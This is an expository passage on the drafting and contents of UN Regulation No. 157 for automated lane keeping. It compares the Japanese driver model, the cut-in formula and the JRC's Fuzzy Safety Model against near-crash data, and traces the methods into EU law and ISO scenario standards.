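China had less influence on this text. It had hosted a meeting of the original task force, and one of GRVA's vice-chairs was Chinese, but in February the UN secretary had to introduce China's comments on the test specifications (China, 2020) on the vice-chair's behalf. The secretary agreed to find the necessary clarifications and send them to the Chinese expert. China also had less at stake, because it does not belong to the 1958 Agreement and so the regulation would not bind it.

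GRVA used a paper of 12 February from OICA, the carmakers' association, when it discussed the terms of the cut-in formula. OICA also wanted an ALKS to be able to leave its lane in an emergency or when stopping after the driver fails to respond, and the British expert agreed. GRVA would not allow this while the draft had no provisions on how to change lanes safely. The UK tried again in March with its *Proposal for additional requirements to the ALKS Regulation (GRVA-06-02)* (2020). The published regulation marks the paragraph on lane changes "reserved" and forbids a car to cross the lane marking, even while swerving.

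At the February session, the Japanese expert went through the appendix on critical scenarios, using the slides in GRVA's *ALKS* (2020). The Russian expert wanted the drafters to clarify how those scenarios related to the requirement in the main text. The Commission's expert said the numbers in the appendix and the main text should be consistent.

GRVA had the secretary merge the separate drafts, and the secretary produced two more revisions by the end of the week. A new version of the appendix followed in early March. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as basing the performance criteria on how a "driver model" responds. The full text, which still included both the formula and the driver model, went to WP.29 on 20 April, nine weeks before the vote.

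### The competent and careful driver model

A simulated human driver takes the place of the automated system in the scenario. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash is considered preventable and the automated car has to avoid it too. Otherwise, the automated car is allowed to crash, although it might do better, according to the annex.

The main text refers to a "competent and careful" human driver. The annex calls the same driver "skilled and attentive" and defines the driver's performance numerically. It covers cut-ins, sudden braking by the car in front, and "cut-outs", in which the car in front leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, such as a stopped car. The simulated driver brakes but never steers to avoid a collision, on the assumption that only braking helps at these low speeds.

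In a cut-in, the driver goes through these steps:

1. The other car drifts sideways in its own lane. Cars normally wander by up to 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane, so the driver ignores anything less than that. The clock starts when the centre of the other car passes this limit.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that the other car is cutting in.
3. Another 0.75 seconds go by before the car begins to slow down.
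4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 G (about 7.6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road) and stays there.

The model also has a time-to-collision limit of 2 seconds, above which the driver sees no danger and does not brake.

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), the text as amended in September 2021, gives the origin of each number in a few words:

| Value | Stated origin |
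|---|---|
| Wandering zone of 0.375 m | "derived from research by Japan" |
| Risk evaluation of 0.4 s | "from research by Japan"; elsewhere, driving simulator data in Japan |
| Delay of 0.75 s before braking | "common data in Japan" |
| 0.6 s to reach 0.774 G | "from experiments by NHTSA and Japan" |
| 0.6 s to reach 0.85 G, once the other car is fully in front | UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking |
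| Time to collision of 2 s | UN guidelines on warning signals |
| Highest sideways speed of the other car | "real world data in Japan" |

These references are thin support for numbers used to decide which crashes are a car's fault. They name no study and give no sample size. "Common data in Japan" is too vague to identify a source. A sceptic could also ask why a car in a German traffic jam should have to match drivers' reaction times measured in a Japanese simulator.

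There is a reasonable defence, though, because every assumption is stated openly as a number, and anyone with better data can propose a different one. There is also little obvious reason for Japanese drivers to be much faster or slower than others at moving a foot to the brake. The speed at which people cut in is the number most likely to vary between countries, because it depends on local traffic.

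The annex also lists the quantities that describe a scenario: the starting speeds, the distances between the cars along and across the road, the sideways speed, and how hard the other car brakes. This is a logical scenario, although the annex doesn't call it one. For cut-ins, diagrams show the results for an automated car travelling at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h.

However, the annex omits much of SAKURA's work on probability. It gives only the highest sideways speed in the Japanese data and sets no threshold for how rare a cut-in must be before it stops being "reasonably foreseeable". In effect, the regulation adopted the Japanese account of "preventable" but left the meaning of "foreseeable" largely open.

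### The formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2

The main text takes a shorter route. An ALKS must avoid a collision with a car cutting in whenever

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC is the time to collision and *v* is the difference between the two cars' speeds. The test applies at the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

The formula describes a car that holds its speed for 0.35 seconds, then brakes at a steady 6 m/s² until it is no faster than the car in front. If *v* is the initial difference between their speeds, the gap shrinks by 0.35 × *v* during the delay and by *v*² / (2 × 6) during the braking. The sum is the smallest safe gap, and dividing it by *v* converts it to a time. JRC researchers later described this as a driver model implicit in the regulation.

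The automated car has at least 1.07 seconds to react, close to the 1.15 seconds that the Japanese driver needs. This total adds the formula's reaction time of 0.35 seconds to the 0.72 seconds or more for which the other car's sideways movement must have been visible before the moment of measurement. The formula also applies only if the other car holds a steady speed, lower than that of the ALKS car.

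Germany appears to have proposed the formula first, though this is not certain. Germany's *ALKS* (2020), the paper of 10 February, explained the reasons for the cut-in requirement. Later that year, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) labelled the formula "DE" in a comparison in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition*. They also cited Japan's paper of 23 January as showing that the formula's results differ little from those of the Japanese model, so some version of the formula must have been under discussion by then. It may have been introduced with the Franco-German requirements, since the UN's records link France and Germany's *ALKS* (2020) to a draft from the previous month's session.

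Germany's role in the drafting is easy to document, but it is hard to show that the formula came from PEGASUS, the country's 34-million-euro research project. None of the 2020 papers on GlobalAutoRegs' list has the project's name in its title, and the formula's delay followed by steady braking is textbook physics that did not require a research project.

### One cut-in under both rules

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves in from the next lane. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second.

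Take the simulated driver first. For 1.15 seconds nothing happens, and the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres. While the braking builds up it shrinks by another 2.9 metres, and the closing speed falls to 3.3 metres per second. Full braking deals with the rest in 0.7 metres. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10.0 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone. That is a time to collision of 1.8 seconds, inside the 2-second limit. (In the JRC's version the car also slows very slightly before the brakes come on, which would cut the figure to about 9.6 metres.)

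The formula gives 5.56 / 12 + 0.35, or 0.81 seconds. At this closing speed that is 4.5 metres.

The 10.0 metres and the 4.5 metres apply at different moments, so the formula is not necessarily more than twice as demanding for the car. The other car leaves its wandering zone before it crosses the line, and the gap keeps shrinking in between. How much it shrinks depends on how fast the other car moves sideways.

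This comparison of the rules assumes lanes 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.9 metres wide, and ignores the thickness of the painted line. When the car is in the middle of its lane, its side is 0.8 metres from the line. When it leaves the wandering zone, its side is 0.425 metres from the line. It then has to go 0.3 metres past the line, so it moves another 0.725 metres sideways. The table converts the formula's 4.5 metres into the gap when the car leaves the wandering zone, assuming that the automated car has not yet braked.

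| Sideways speed | Time between the two moments | Gap needed, driver model | Gap needed, formula | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.45 s | 10.0 m | 12.6 m | Driver model |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.97 s | 10.0 m | 9.9 m | About equal |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.73 s | 10.0 m | 8.5 m | Formula |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.48 s | 10.0 m | 7.2 m | Formula |

A smaller number is stricter because the car has to avoid the crash from a shorter distance. Which rule is stricter changes at a sideways speed of about 0.74 m/s, or about 0.87 m/s with lanes 3.75 metres wide.

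When the other car drifts slowly toward the line, the simulated driver notices it early and is already braking when it gets there. The formula does not account for that extra warning. When the other car darts across, the simulated driver is still reacting as it crosses the line, while under the formula braking starts 0.35 seconds after the crossing.

The formula does not apply to very fast cut-ins. A car that starts from the middle of its lane moves 1.1 metres sideways before the moment of measurement, and the formula applies only if this takes at least 0.72 seconds. At sideways speeds above about 1.5 m/s, it takes less. The fastest cut-ins, which are the ones people worry about, are therefore judged by the general standard of a competent and careful driver.

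Ciuffo and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison in simulation, with the automated car at 60 km/h and closing speeds of 10, 30 and 50 km/h. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, they judged the two rules equivalent, except that the Japanese model counted somewhat fewer cut-ins as preventable and so was slightly less demanding of the car. The Commission had asked for consistent numbers, and although the numbers in the two rules still differed, their results were nearly consistent.

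Even if the formula and the driver model nearly agree, they have different uses. An engineer can check the formula on a test track with one measurement. The driver model needs a simulator, but it also covers cut-outs and sudden braking.

In September 2020, three months after the vote, CLEPA and OICA wanted the formula's wording clarified. Their list of points in GRVA's *UN R157* includes an "anticipated" time to collision in the cut-in scenario. The word matters if a good system brakes before the other car reaches the line, because early braking changes the time to collision, which the formula uses.

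### What the regulation required and what it only advised

The safety principle itself became binding. Under paragraph 5.1.1 an ALKS must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the paragraph does not limit this to collisions with injuries. The car must also:

- stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane;
- avoid hitting a car in front that brakes as hard as it can, if that car had not just cut in too close;
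- avoid a car cutting in, when the formula and its conditions apply;
- avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

In all other conditions, the car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. That standard is also binding, but under the amended text the Japanese model of such a driver is non-binding and "may be taken as guidance".

The first version, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), required manufacturers to demonstrate this level of performance "by taking guidance from" the appendix. The 2021 amendment softened that phrase and put the driver model in its own annex. But the annex kept its strict opening, under which simulations with the model determine when an ALKS "shall avoid a collision".

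Because the Japanese numbers are "guidance", a manufacturer can formally use other evidence to show that its car matches a careful driver. But in 2020 the regulation offered no other numbers for what a careful driver can do, so a manufacturer that ignored the Japanese ones had to develop its own and persuade an approval authority to accept them. Most engineers would use the Japanese numbers instead.

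In one respect, the binding rules require more than the simulated driver could manage. At 60 km/h, an ALKS may follow another car at a distance of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. If the car in front brakes at 1 G, it stops in about 14 metres, which leaves the car behind 41 metres to stop. A human driver with the model's reactions and brakes needs a little over 42. In the annex, the simulated driver avoids this crash from a distance of 2 seconds, but the automated car has to avoid it from 1.6 seconds.

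The rest of the safety case depends on an audit. The manufacturer has to explain how it selected scenarios, which hazards it analysed and how it validated the system. The authority makes spot checks and then tests the car on a track and in real traffic. Under the original text, the manufacturer also had to show that the system would not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Steininger thought nobody could prove this kind of claim statistically in advance, but the regulation still required the manufacturer to demonstrate it and left the authority to judge the demonstration.

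The audit also gave some ISO standards indirect influence. Auditors must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers electronic failures, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers systems that cause harm even though no part has failed. The regulation does not require manufacturers to follow either standard, but a company that knows its auditors have studied both will tend to present its evidence in the standards' terms.

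### Entry into force and the first approvals

The Secretary-General circulated the draft on 22 July 2020, and the regulation took effect on 22 January 2021. The UN treaty record shows that the regulation applied from the first day in 54 parties, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Uganda, the Philippines and Kyrgyzstan have since brought the number to 57.

Mutual recognition is more complicated for an ALKS than for headlamps because an ALKS must comply with the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, and those rules are still national. The manufacturer therefore lists on the approval form the countries where the system has passed an assessment against local rules.

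Japan had begun revising its own safety regulations before the UN vote, and it notified GRVA in February 2020. That November its transport ministry approved Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot for the Legend saloon. This was a national approval because the UN regulation was not yet in force. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in the S-Class.

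### The European Commission's researchers object

The JRC was never satisfied with the simulated driver. In November 2020 Ciuffo and colleagues presented their criticisms at a workshop run by SIP-adus, one of the Japanese research programmes. They praised the Japanese approach as transparent, simple and analytical, but said that nobody had properly validated its results and that it would be hard to extend to more complicated traffic. They added that the "attentive driver" might not represent real drivers, and that the approach did not account for modern technology's ability to react faster than any human.

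The driver model also determines which scenarios are left out of testing. If the simulated driver crashes in a scenario, the scenario counts as unpreventable and an automated car doesn't have to be tested on it. If the simulated driver is slightly too clumsy, the rule therefore removes tests that a good system could pass and a bad one would fail.

The JRC's alternative was a "safety envelope", a space that the car must keep clear around itself. Its example was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the Intel company Mobileye. RSS calculates the distance a car needs to stop if the one in front brakes abruptly, and the distance it needs at the side. When both distances become too short, the car brakes, even if the other car hasn't crossed the lane line yet. In the JRC's simulations, many more cut-ins were preventable with RSS than with either the Japanese model or the formula.

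RSS did not do better than the Japanese driver model in every case. In some very close cut-ins, the RSS car braked and crashed, while the car using the Japanese model avoided a crash by not braking, and the other car ended up behind it. The JRC called this unrealistic, which seems right, because a careful driver would have reacted to the cut-in.

Ciuffo and colleagues suggested combining the human model and the envelope, so that a crash would count as unpreventable only if both failed to avoid it. They admitted that the envelope can't show whether automated cars are statistically better than people, and that fixed values could hold back innovation if regulators made the envelope a requirement for how cars drive.

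Industry had a rival method that used a more elaborate driver model, whose simulated accident rate came close to the real one on German motorways. An automated system would be safe enough if it had fewer accidents than the simulated driver across all the simulations. This standard is close to the target that PEGASUS had taken from Germany's ethics commission, and it removes the need to sort crashes into preventable and unpreventable. The JRC liked that the method defined "safe" explicitly, but doubted that outsiders could check the calibration or tell whether the simulated scenarios represented real traffic.

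The Japanese driver model stayed in the regulation, although the JRC had thought that a technology-based standard could replace the human driver model altogether once the first automated systems were on the market. The JRC's own simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, was later added to the regulation.

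## 2021 to 2024: Europe adds a second driver model and researchers test both

Germany wanted to widen Regulation No. 157 before it took effect. In September 2020, three months after the vote, the German expert brought two proposals to GRVA, one to raise the top speed for automated lane keeping from 60 to 130 km/h and one to let the cars change lanes. According to GRVA's session report, eleven delegations, including China, France, the UK and the European Commission, were "rather supportive". Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was revising its own traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States supported neither proposal and pointed to the framework document in which WP.29 had set GRVA's priorities.

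GRVA consulted WP.29's steering committee, and by January 2021 a special interest group was meeting to work on the changes. Japan's expert backed the group that February but called its timetable ambitious and asked for time to coordinate with VMAD, the group on validation methods. The American expert wanted to separate lane changes made for convenience from emergency lane changes and higher speeds. He thought the convenience lane changes belonged with the group writing general requirements for automated driving.

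### Why motorway speeds strained the first model

The Japanese model doesn't brake until a collision is less than 2 seconds away, which does little harm in a traffic jam. But suppose an automated car is doing 130 km/h when a car doing 20 km/h pulls out of a queue in the next lane. The gap closes at 110 km/h, so the simulated driver doesn't brake until the cars are 61 metres apart. Even with the hardest braking the regulation allows it, it needs a gap of about 65 metres to slow to 20 km/h. It therefore crashes however far ahead the other car pulled out, and the crash counts as unpreventable, even though a real driver would have eased off long before.

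Researchers at the European Commission's JRC made a more general version of this complaint in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Mattas and colleagues point out that both the Japanese model and the cut-in formula in the regulation's main text allow only two responses, no reaction or full braking. Defensive drivers slow down gently when they anticipate danger, and so avoid many emergencies.

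The carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, were wary of the Commission's alternative approach. The United Nations papers on the regulation include their "observations" on it, dated 16 April 2021. EC and JRC's *Alternative assessment of ALKS performance* (2021) answered OICA's comments in May. The JRC presented its new model at the end of June, and eight days later the associations filed two more papers, one on their "concerns" with the proposed performance model and one on which decelerations were feasible. Japan concentrated on lane changes and proposed its own method of validating scenarios for them.

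### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The JRC's simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the predicted threat. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false. The amended regulation published by the United Nations in March 2023 sets out the calculation for a cut-in.

The *lateral check* tests whether the two cars' paths will cross. The other car has to be ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the automated car. The model then compares the time the other car needs to close the sideways distance with the time the automated car needs to get completely past it. If the first is shorter than the second plus 0.1 seconds, a collision is possible.

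The *longitudinal check* produces two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score allows for the possibility that the other car will brake hard, at 7 m/s². Let *u* be the automated car's speed and *w* the other car's, both in metres per second. The model calculates

safe distance = 0.75*u* + *u*² / (2 × 4) − *w*² / (2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75*u* + *u*² / (2 × 6) − *w*² / (2 × 7)

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking and 6 m/s² is the model's maximum braking. The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the actual gap, then gives a score of 0 if the result exceeds the safe distance and 1 if it is below the unsafe distance. Between those two distances, the score rises linearly as the gap shrinks.

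The critical score assumes that the other car holds its speed. If the automated car has also been driving at a steady speed, the safe distance is 0.75*v* + *v*²/8 and the unsafe distance is 0.75*v* + *v*²/12, where *v* is the difference between the two speeds.

When the critical score is zero, the braking is 4 m/s² times the proactive score. When the critical score is above zero, the braking is 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score, up to the maximum of 6 m/s². The table applies these formulas to the cut-in from the previous section, with the automated car at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h.

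| Gap when the model makes the check | Proactive score | Critical score | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 42.4 m | 0 | 0 | None |
| 35 m | 0.55 | 0 | 2.2 m/s² |
| 28.8 m to 8.0 m | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 7.4 m | 1 | 0.5 | 5 m/s² |
| Less than 6.7 m | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

In this scenario, the Japanese model does nothing until the gap is down to 11.1 metres, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². The European model brakes less hard, so its advantage comes entirely from braking earlier.

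### The JRC's own comparison

Mattas and colleagues compared four ways of deciding which crashes are preventable: the two in the regulation, Mobileye's RSS rules and their own Fuzzy Safety Model. They tested all four on highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of cut-ins that counted as unpreventable, and the Fuzzy Safety Model matched the real traffic best.

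The JRC team designed one of the four models it tested, and the choice of data also matters. People rarely crash in everyday traffic, so recordings of it can show that a model is too clumsy if the model declares a cut-in unpreventable when the recorded driver avoided a crash. The recordings are much less useful for identifying a model that avoids crashes no human could have avoided. The team did notice that its own model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

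### Two models in one annex

In January 2022 GRVA combined the texts on speed and lane changes and sent them to WP.29 for a vote that June. The amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, though countries may still grant approvals under the older version.

The annex on critical scenarios now contains the Japanese driver model as "Performance model 1" and the Fuzzy Safety Model as "Performance model 2". Manufacturers and authorities can use either as guidance, and the annex has no rule for cases where the two give different results. The results charts for the first model still stop at 60 km/h. For the second, the annex links to the JRC's software, which anyone can run.

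The main text now goes further than the annex, requiring an automated car to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users so that it drives smoothly and reduces risk when a critical situation could be about to arise. The regulation therefore requires, in general terms, the anticipation that Japanese carmakers would leave to competition, but its only numerical account of anticipation is still guidance.

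### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Nobody had tested either model on the events it was meant to assess until Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They used near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own cars over two years. Olleja and Bärgman work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and Markkula works at the University of Leeds. Swedish government agencies and industry partners funded the project, and Volvo Cars paid for part of Markkula's work.

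A search of the SHRP2 database produced 685 cut-ins, of which three were crashes and the rest near-crashes. Researchers on an earlier Chalmers project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. They dropped cases at very low speed or on sharper bends, cases that didn't look dangerous on video, and cases in which the driver was distracted or had steered clear instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues excluded 13 more, mostly because the video was poor, which left 38.

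They reconstructed each event by drawing boxes around the other car in the front-camera video, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. Then they removed the human driver's braking, so the car kept a constant speed until the model braked. The other car followed its recorded path whatever the model did.

| | Human drivers | Japanese-derived model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
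| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Start of braking compared with the human | | Later in 27 (79%), median 0.5 s later | Earlier in 28 (74%), median 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still wholly in its own lane at that moment | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Other car's median position at that moment | 0.23 m short of the line | 0.24 m over it | 0.30 m short of it |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The other 14 can't show whether a model avoids crashes, so the fairer figure for the Japanese-derived model is three crashes in 24, or 13%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. This model never braked in four events, none of which ended in a collision. In three of them, the other car sped up and the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds. In the fourth, the automated car was already passing when the model registered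 the cut-in.

All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. The first model brakes no sooner than 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its wandering zone. A car drifting at 0.5 m/s covers about 0.6 metres in that time. At 1.8 m/s, the highest sideways speed in the Japanese data, it covers 2.1 metres and is almost entirely in the automated car's lane before the braking starts. The model has no measure of urgency, although people react to how urgent a situation looks.

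The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite weakness. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. The lateral check explains this. At the 35-metre gap from the table, with both cars 4.5 metres long and centred in 3.5-metre lanes, the automated car needs about eight seconds to get past, so a sideways drift of only 0.2 m/s counts as a threat. Cars often drift that fast without changing lanes.

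### How far 38 events can be trusted

The human drivers have a perfect record because the sample contains only near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues reply that crashes made up less than 0.5% of the original 685 events, so leaving them out can't have changed much. That seems right, although the 38 near-crashes in the sample were probably more dangerous than the average of the 685, and a different driver might have crashed in some of them.

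The researchers judged these drivers to be about average or somewhat worse. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and younger drivers tend to be slower to spot hazards. SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so it missed drivers who had slowed down early, as well as lucky ones who never noticed the hazard. Leaving out distracted drivers, however, would have made the sample better. If the researchers are right, a "competent and careful" driver ought to brake earlier than these drivers did, but the first model usually braked later.

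By the same reasoning, the second model looks better than the raw figures suggest, because a careful driver would also brake early in some of those cases. However, braking two seconds early for a harmless wobble is harder to justify.

All the events took place on American roads, and the researchers ignored other traffic that might have made a driver brake. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the basic finding about fast cut-ins, which follows from how the first model works.

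### What this means for a pass mark

Under the first model, the three crashes would count as unpreventable. An automated car could therefore hit the other vehicle in the same situation and still meet that benchmark, even though three fairly ordinary American drivers avoided a collision. The second model counts all three crashes as preventable. The choice of model can decide whether a car passes, and the annex leaves that choice open.

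A driver model that is too careful causes a subtler problem. Suppose a car in the next lane wobbles, straightens up, and swerves across two seconds later. The Fuzzy Safety Model may have braked at the wobble and be far enough back to avoid the crash. The crash then counts as preventable under the regulation's test, even though a careful human who sensibly ignored the wobble would have been hit. This makes the pass mark higher than the human standard it is supposed to represent.

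Olleja and colleagues would generally like an automated car to react neither later nor earlier than the benchmark, partly because needless braking annoys passengers and can surprise drivers behind. But the models are meant for classifying crashes, and manufacturers don't have to build cars that drive like them. A safety regulator should surely prefer a benchmark that is somewhat too strict to one that is too lenient, provided that manufacturers can meet it without making their cars brake whenever a nearby vehicle drifts slightly.

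The researchers suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as how soon the other car will arrive as it moves sideways, and testing any new model against crashes as well as near-crashes. They also point to NIEON, a model from the robotaxi company Waymo in which the driver reacts when traffic no longer behaves as expected.

### Japan keeps its numbers

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has kept its model. The March 2026 edition of its framework uses the same values as the regulation and gives much fuller sources for them:

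- The 0.75-second delay before braking is the figure that Japan's police and courts use in accident cases. A World Health Organization manual uses 1 second.
- The maximum braking of 0.774 G comes from a Japanese experiment with 183 drivers who had taken safe-driving training. The 67 ordinary drivers in it managed 0.689 G.
- The 0.4 seconds for judging the danger comes from 20 ordinary drivers in a simulator. They took about 0.8 seconds the first time and 0.4 the second, when they were on the lookout for a cut-in.
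- The 0.375-metre limit of the wandering zone is half the median width over which cars wander within their lanes, so half of all lane-keeping cars wander more.

This answers the criticism that the numbers had no basis, but it makes the near-crash results harder to explain. The simulated driver brakes harder than ordinary people and is already expecting a cut-in, yet it usually brakes later than the Americans did. Its reflexes can't be the main problem, so the fault is more likely in the trigger, which depends only on position. Lowering the 0.375-metre threshold would cause more false alarms, because many cars already wander further than that, and raising it would delay braking even more. Using sideways speed as well would be one way to avoid this trade-off.

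JAMA now also sets a separate standard for cases where the automated car creates the risk, for instance by changing lanes. The car must not force another driver to brake or swerve suddenly, a rule based on a definition in Japan's Road Traffic Act.

### What the EU took for driverless vehicles

Two months after the UN vote, the EU wrote its own rules for vehicles that need no driver, such as shuttles and robotaxis on set routes or in set areas. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adopts the UN's scenarios for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways by referring to them. It repeats the UN sentence on anticipatory behaviour almost word for word.

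For cut-ins the Commission used neither simulated driver. It took the UN formula, with the same conditions for when it applies, and cut the fixed delay from 0.35 to 0.25 seconds:

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 s

At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the regulation requires a driverless car to avoid a crash if the gap is at least 4.0 metres, compared with 4.5 metres under the UN formula. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² so that they don't fall, and the minimum gap rises to 7.3 metres. It also protects cyclists who move into the lane.

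A manufacturer may depart from these values if it documents its reasons, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and backs this up with data from the road. The manufacturer also sets its own overall safety target. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation.

The three levels of scenario from PEGASUS also reached EU law here. An appendix sets out how manufacturers can get from functional and logical scenarios to concrete ones. They can derive scenarios from recorded data, as PEGASUS largely did, or from expert knowledge of what could go wrong, which is closer to SAKURA's approach. Under the appendix, the values for critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in databases, a limitation that was one of the objections to relying on recordings.

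At first the EU allowed only 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h, and brought several definitions closer to the UN's. It also dropped the formula for these cars, which must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path while parking, even if a human driver could not have done so.

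## 2018 to 2025: the same methods become ISO standards

While governments were negotiating Regulation No. 157 in Geneva, engineers at ISO turned many of the same methods into voluntary standards. JARI (2024), the Japanese research institute that carries out much of SAKURA's work, dates the start to 2018, when ISO set up a working group on test scenarios for automated driving. Between 2022 and 2025 this group, WG 9, produced five standards, ISO 34501 to 34505.

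WG 9 has a narrower job than GRVA. Its scope, which Nakamura (2024) reproduces in *Trends in International Standardisation for the Safety Evaluation of Automated Driving*, covers how to define, create, use and maintain scenarios and how to validate a system with them. The scope excludes functional requirements, so the group could standardise how engineers test a cut-in but couldn't decide how well a car must handle one.

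### Japan leads the main standard

ISO 34502 sets out how to use scenarios to evaluate the safety of an automated driving system. Japan led the drafting, with Germany as deputy. The fullest accounts of the work come from JARI, which had good reason to emphasize Japan's role.

The Japan Automobile Research Institute's *Demonstration and Support Project for Driverless Vehicles* (2023), a report on SAKURA for the economy ministry (METI), explains that Japan wants other countries to share its approach to safety because it sells cars abroad. The institute did the work under contract to METI and in cooperation with JAMA, the carmakers' association. Two panels advised the project in the 2022 fiscal year. JAMA held six of the 13 seats on the strategy panel and six of the eight on the other. The remaining members came from universities, the companies Denso and Hitachi, and public bodies. According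 to METI's minutes of a later meeting, a participant said Japan should agree on best practice across its industry, present it abroad and win allies for it.

SAKURA had already written a white paper with the EU's HEADSTART project. Around the time ISO 34502 came out, SAKURA was also talking to France's ADScene project, HEADSTART's successor SUNRISE, Germany's VVM and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in the United States. SAKURA, SUNRISE and VVM agreed to work mainly from public documents and open data, and to try to meet twice a year. Most of these talks came too late to affect the standard's first edition.

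In Virginia, the two teams discussed a weakness in the Japanese method, its extrapolation from ordinary traffic to rare events. They agreed that extrapolation can reproduce some dangerous scenes but not the more unusual ones, for which engineers also need accident data.

### What ISO kept and what it made optional

According to JARI, WG 9 agreed on the overall procedure in ISO 34502 on the basis of a Japanese proposal. The contents list of the standard, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), suggests that much of the annex material also came from Japan. The standard has 18 pages of main text and 61 pages of annexes. Annexes A to D, which fill 34 of the 61 annex pages, follow JAMA's division of hazards into traffic, perception and vehicle control. The perception annex alone takes up 21 pages.

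JARI's project report also lists among SAKURA's contributions the material on scenario databases, parameter ranges and the amount of traffic data needed. So ISO included some of the Japanese work on probability that Regulation No. 157 had left out. Nakamura's slides go further and list nine of the twelve annexes as Japanese proposals. One of the nine deals with "positive risk balance", or doing less harm overall than human drivers. PEGASUS had the same target, so the annex may draw at least as much on German work.

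The final text gives the Japanese method a weaker status than JAMA's own framework does. All twelve annexes are "informative", so nobody has to follow them. The main text requires developers to look for risk factors, but they can choose between the Japanese approach, which starts from physical principles, and another called criticality analysis. Comparison with a competent and careful driver, which JAMA uses to define what is preventable, is only one of two suggested ways to set a safety goal. ISO also adds an "abstract" level of scenario between the functional and logical levels, making four levels where PEGASUS had three.

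### From safety goal to test result

ISO's text leads a developer through these steps:

1. Set the safety goals, which ISO calls "safety test objectives". A goal can be a rate, for example that the car's perception system passes on a wrongly perceived object less than once in *y* hours. It can also be a comparison, for example that the car prevents every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent.
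2. Describe all the scenarios the car could meet, given its operational design domain and the manoeuvres it can make. Traffic recordings, accident files, insurance data and expert knowledge can all supply the ranges.
3. Look through these scenarios for risk factors, meaning anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. A scenario with at least one risk factor counts as "critical", and the developer has to specify a representative set of critical scenarios.
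4. Choose test scenarios that cover the whole range well enough. Picking some at random can help to expose dangers that nobody thought of.
5. Fix the exact values and assign each test to a simulator, a track or a public road. Simulators suit large numbers of tests and those too dangerous to stage, while tracks suit rare events and certification tests.
6. Run the tests and compare the results with the goals. If the car misses a goal, the developer changes the system or the tests and goes round again. If it meets them all, the results join the other evidence for approving the vehicle.

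For motorways, JAMA's catalogue can supply the functional scenarios for the third step. The automated car either keeps its lane or changes lanes. The other vehicle speeds up, slows down, cuts in or cuts out. The road is a plain stretch, a merge or a fork. These options combine into 24 scenarios (2 × 4 × 3), and the developer then adds ranges of values to each. ISO also recommends special attention to combinations of mild factors. Snow, poor light and an aggressive cut-in may each be manageable, but together they can be very dangerous.

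ISO's examples of goals contain variables where a regulator would need numbers. One is that a critical behaviour must not occur during *x* hours of test driving, but the example gives neither a value for *x* nor a level of confidence. The value of *x* determines how strong a claim the test can support. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free driving, a developer needs about 30,000 hours without a fault to be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 10,000 hours. A run of 10,000 hours without the fault would support a claim only a third as strong.

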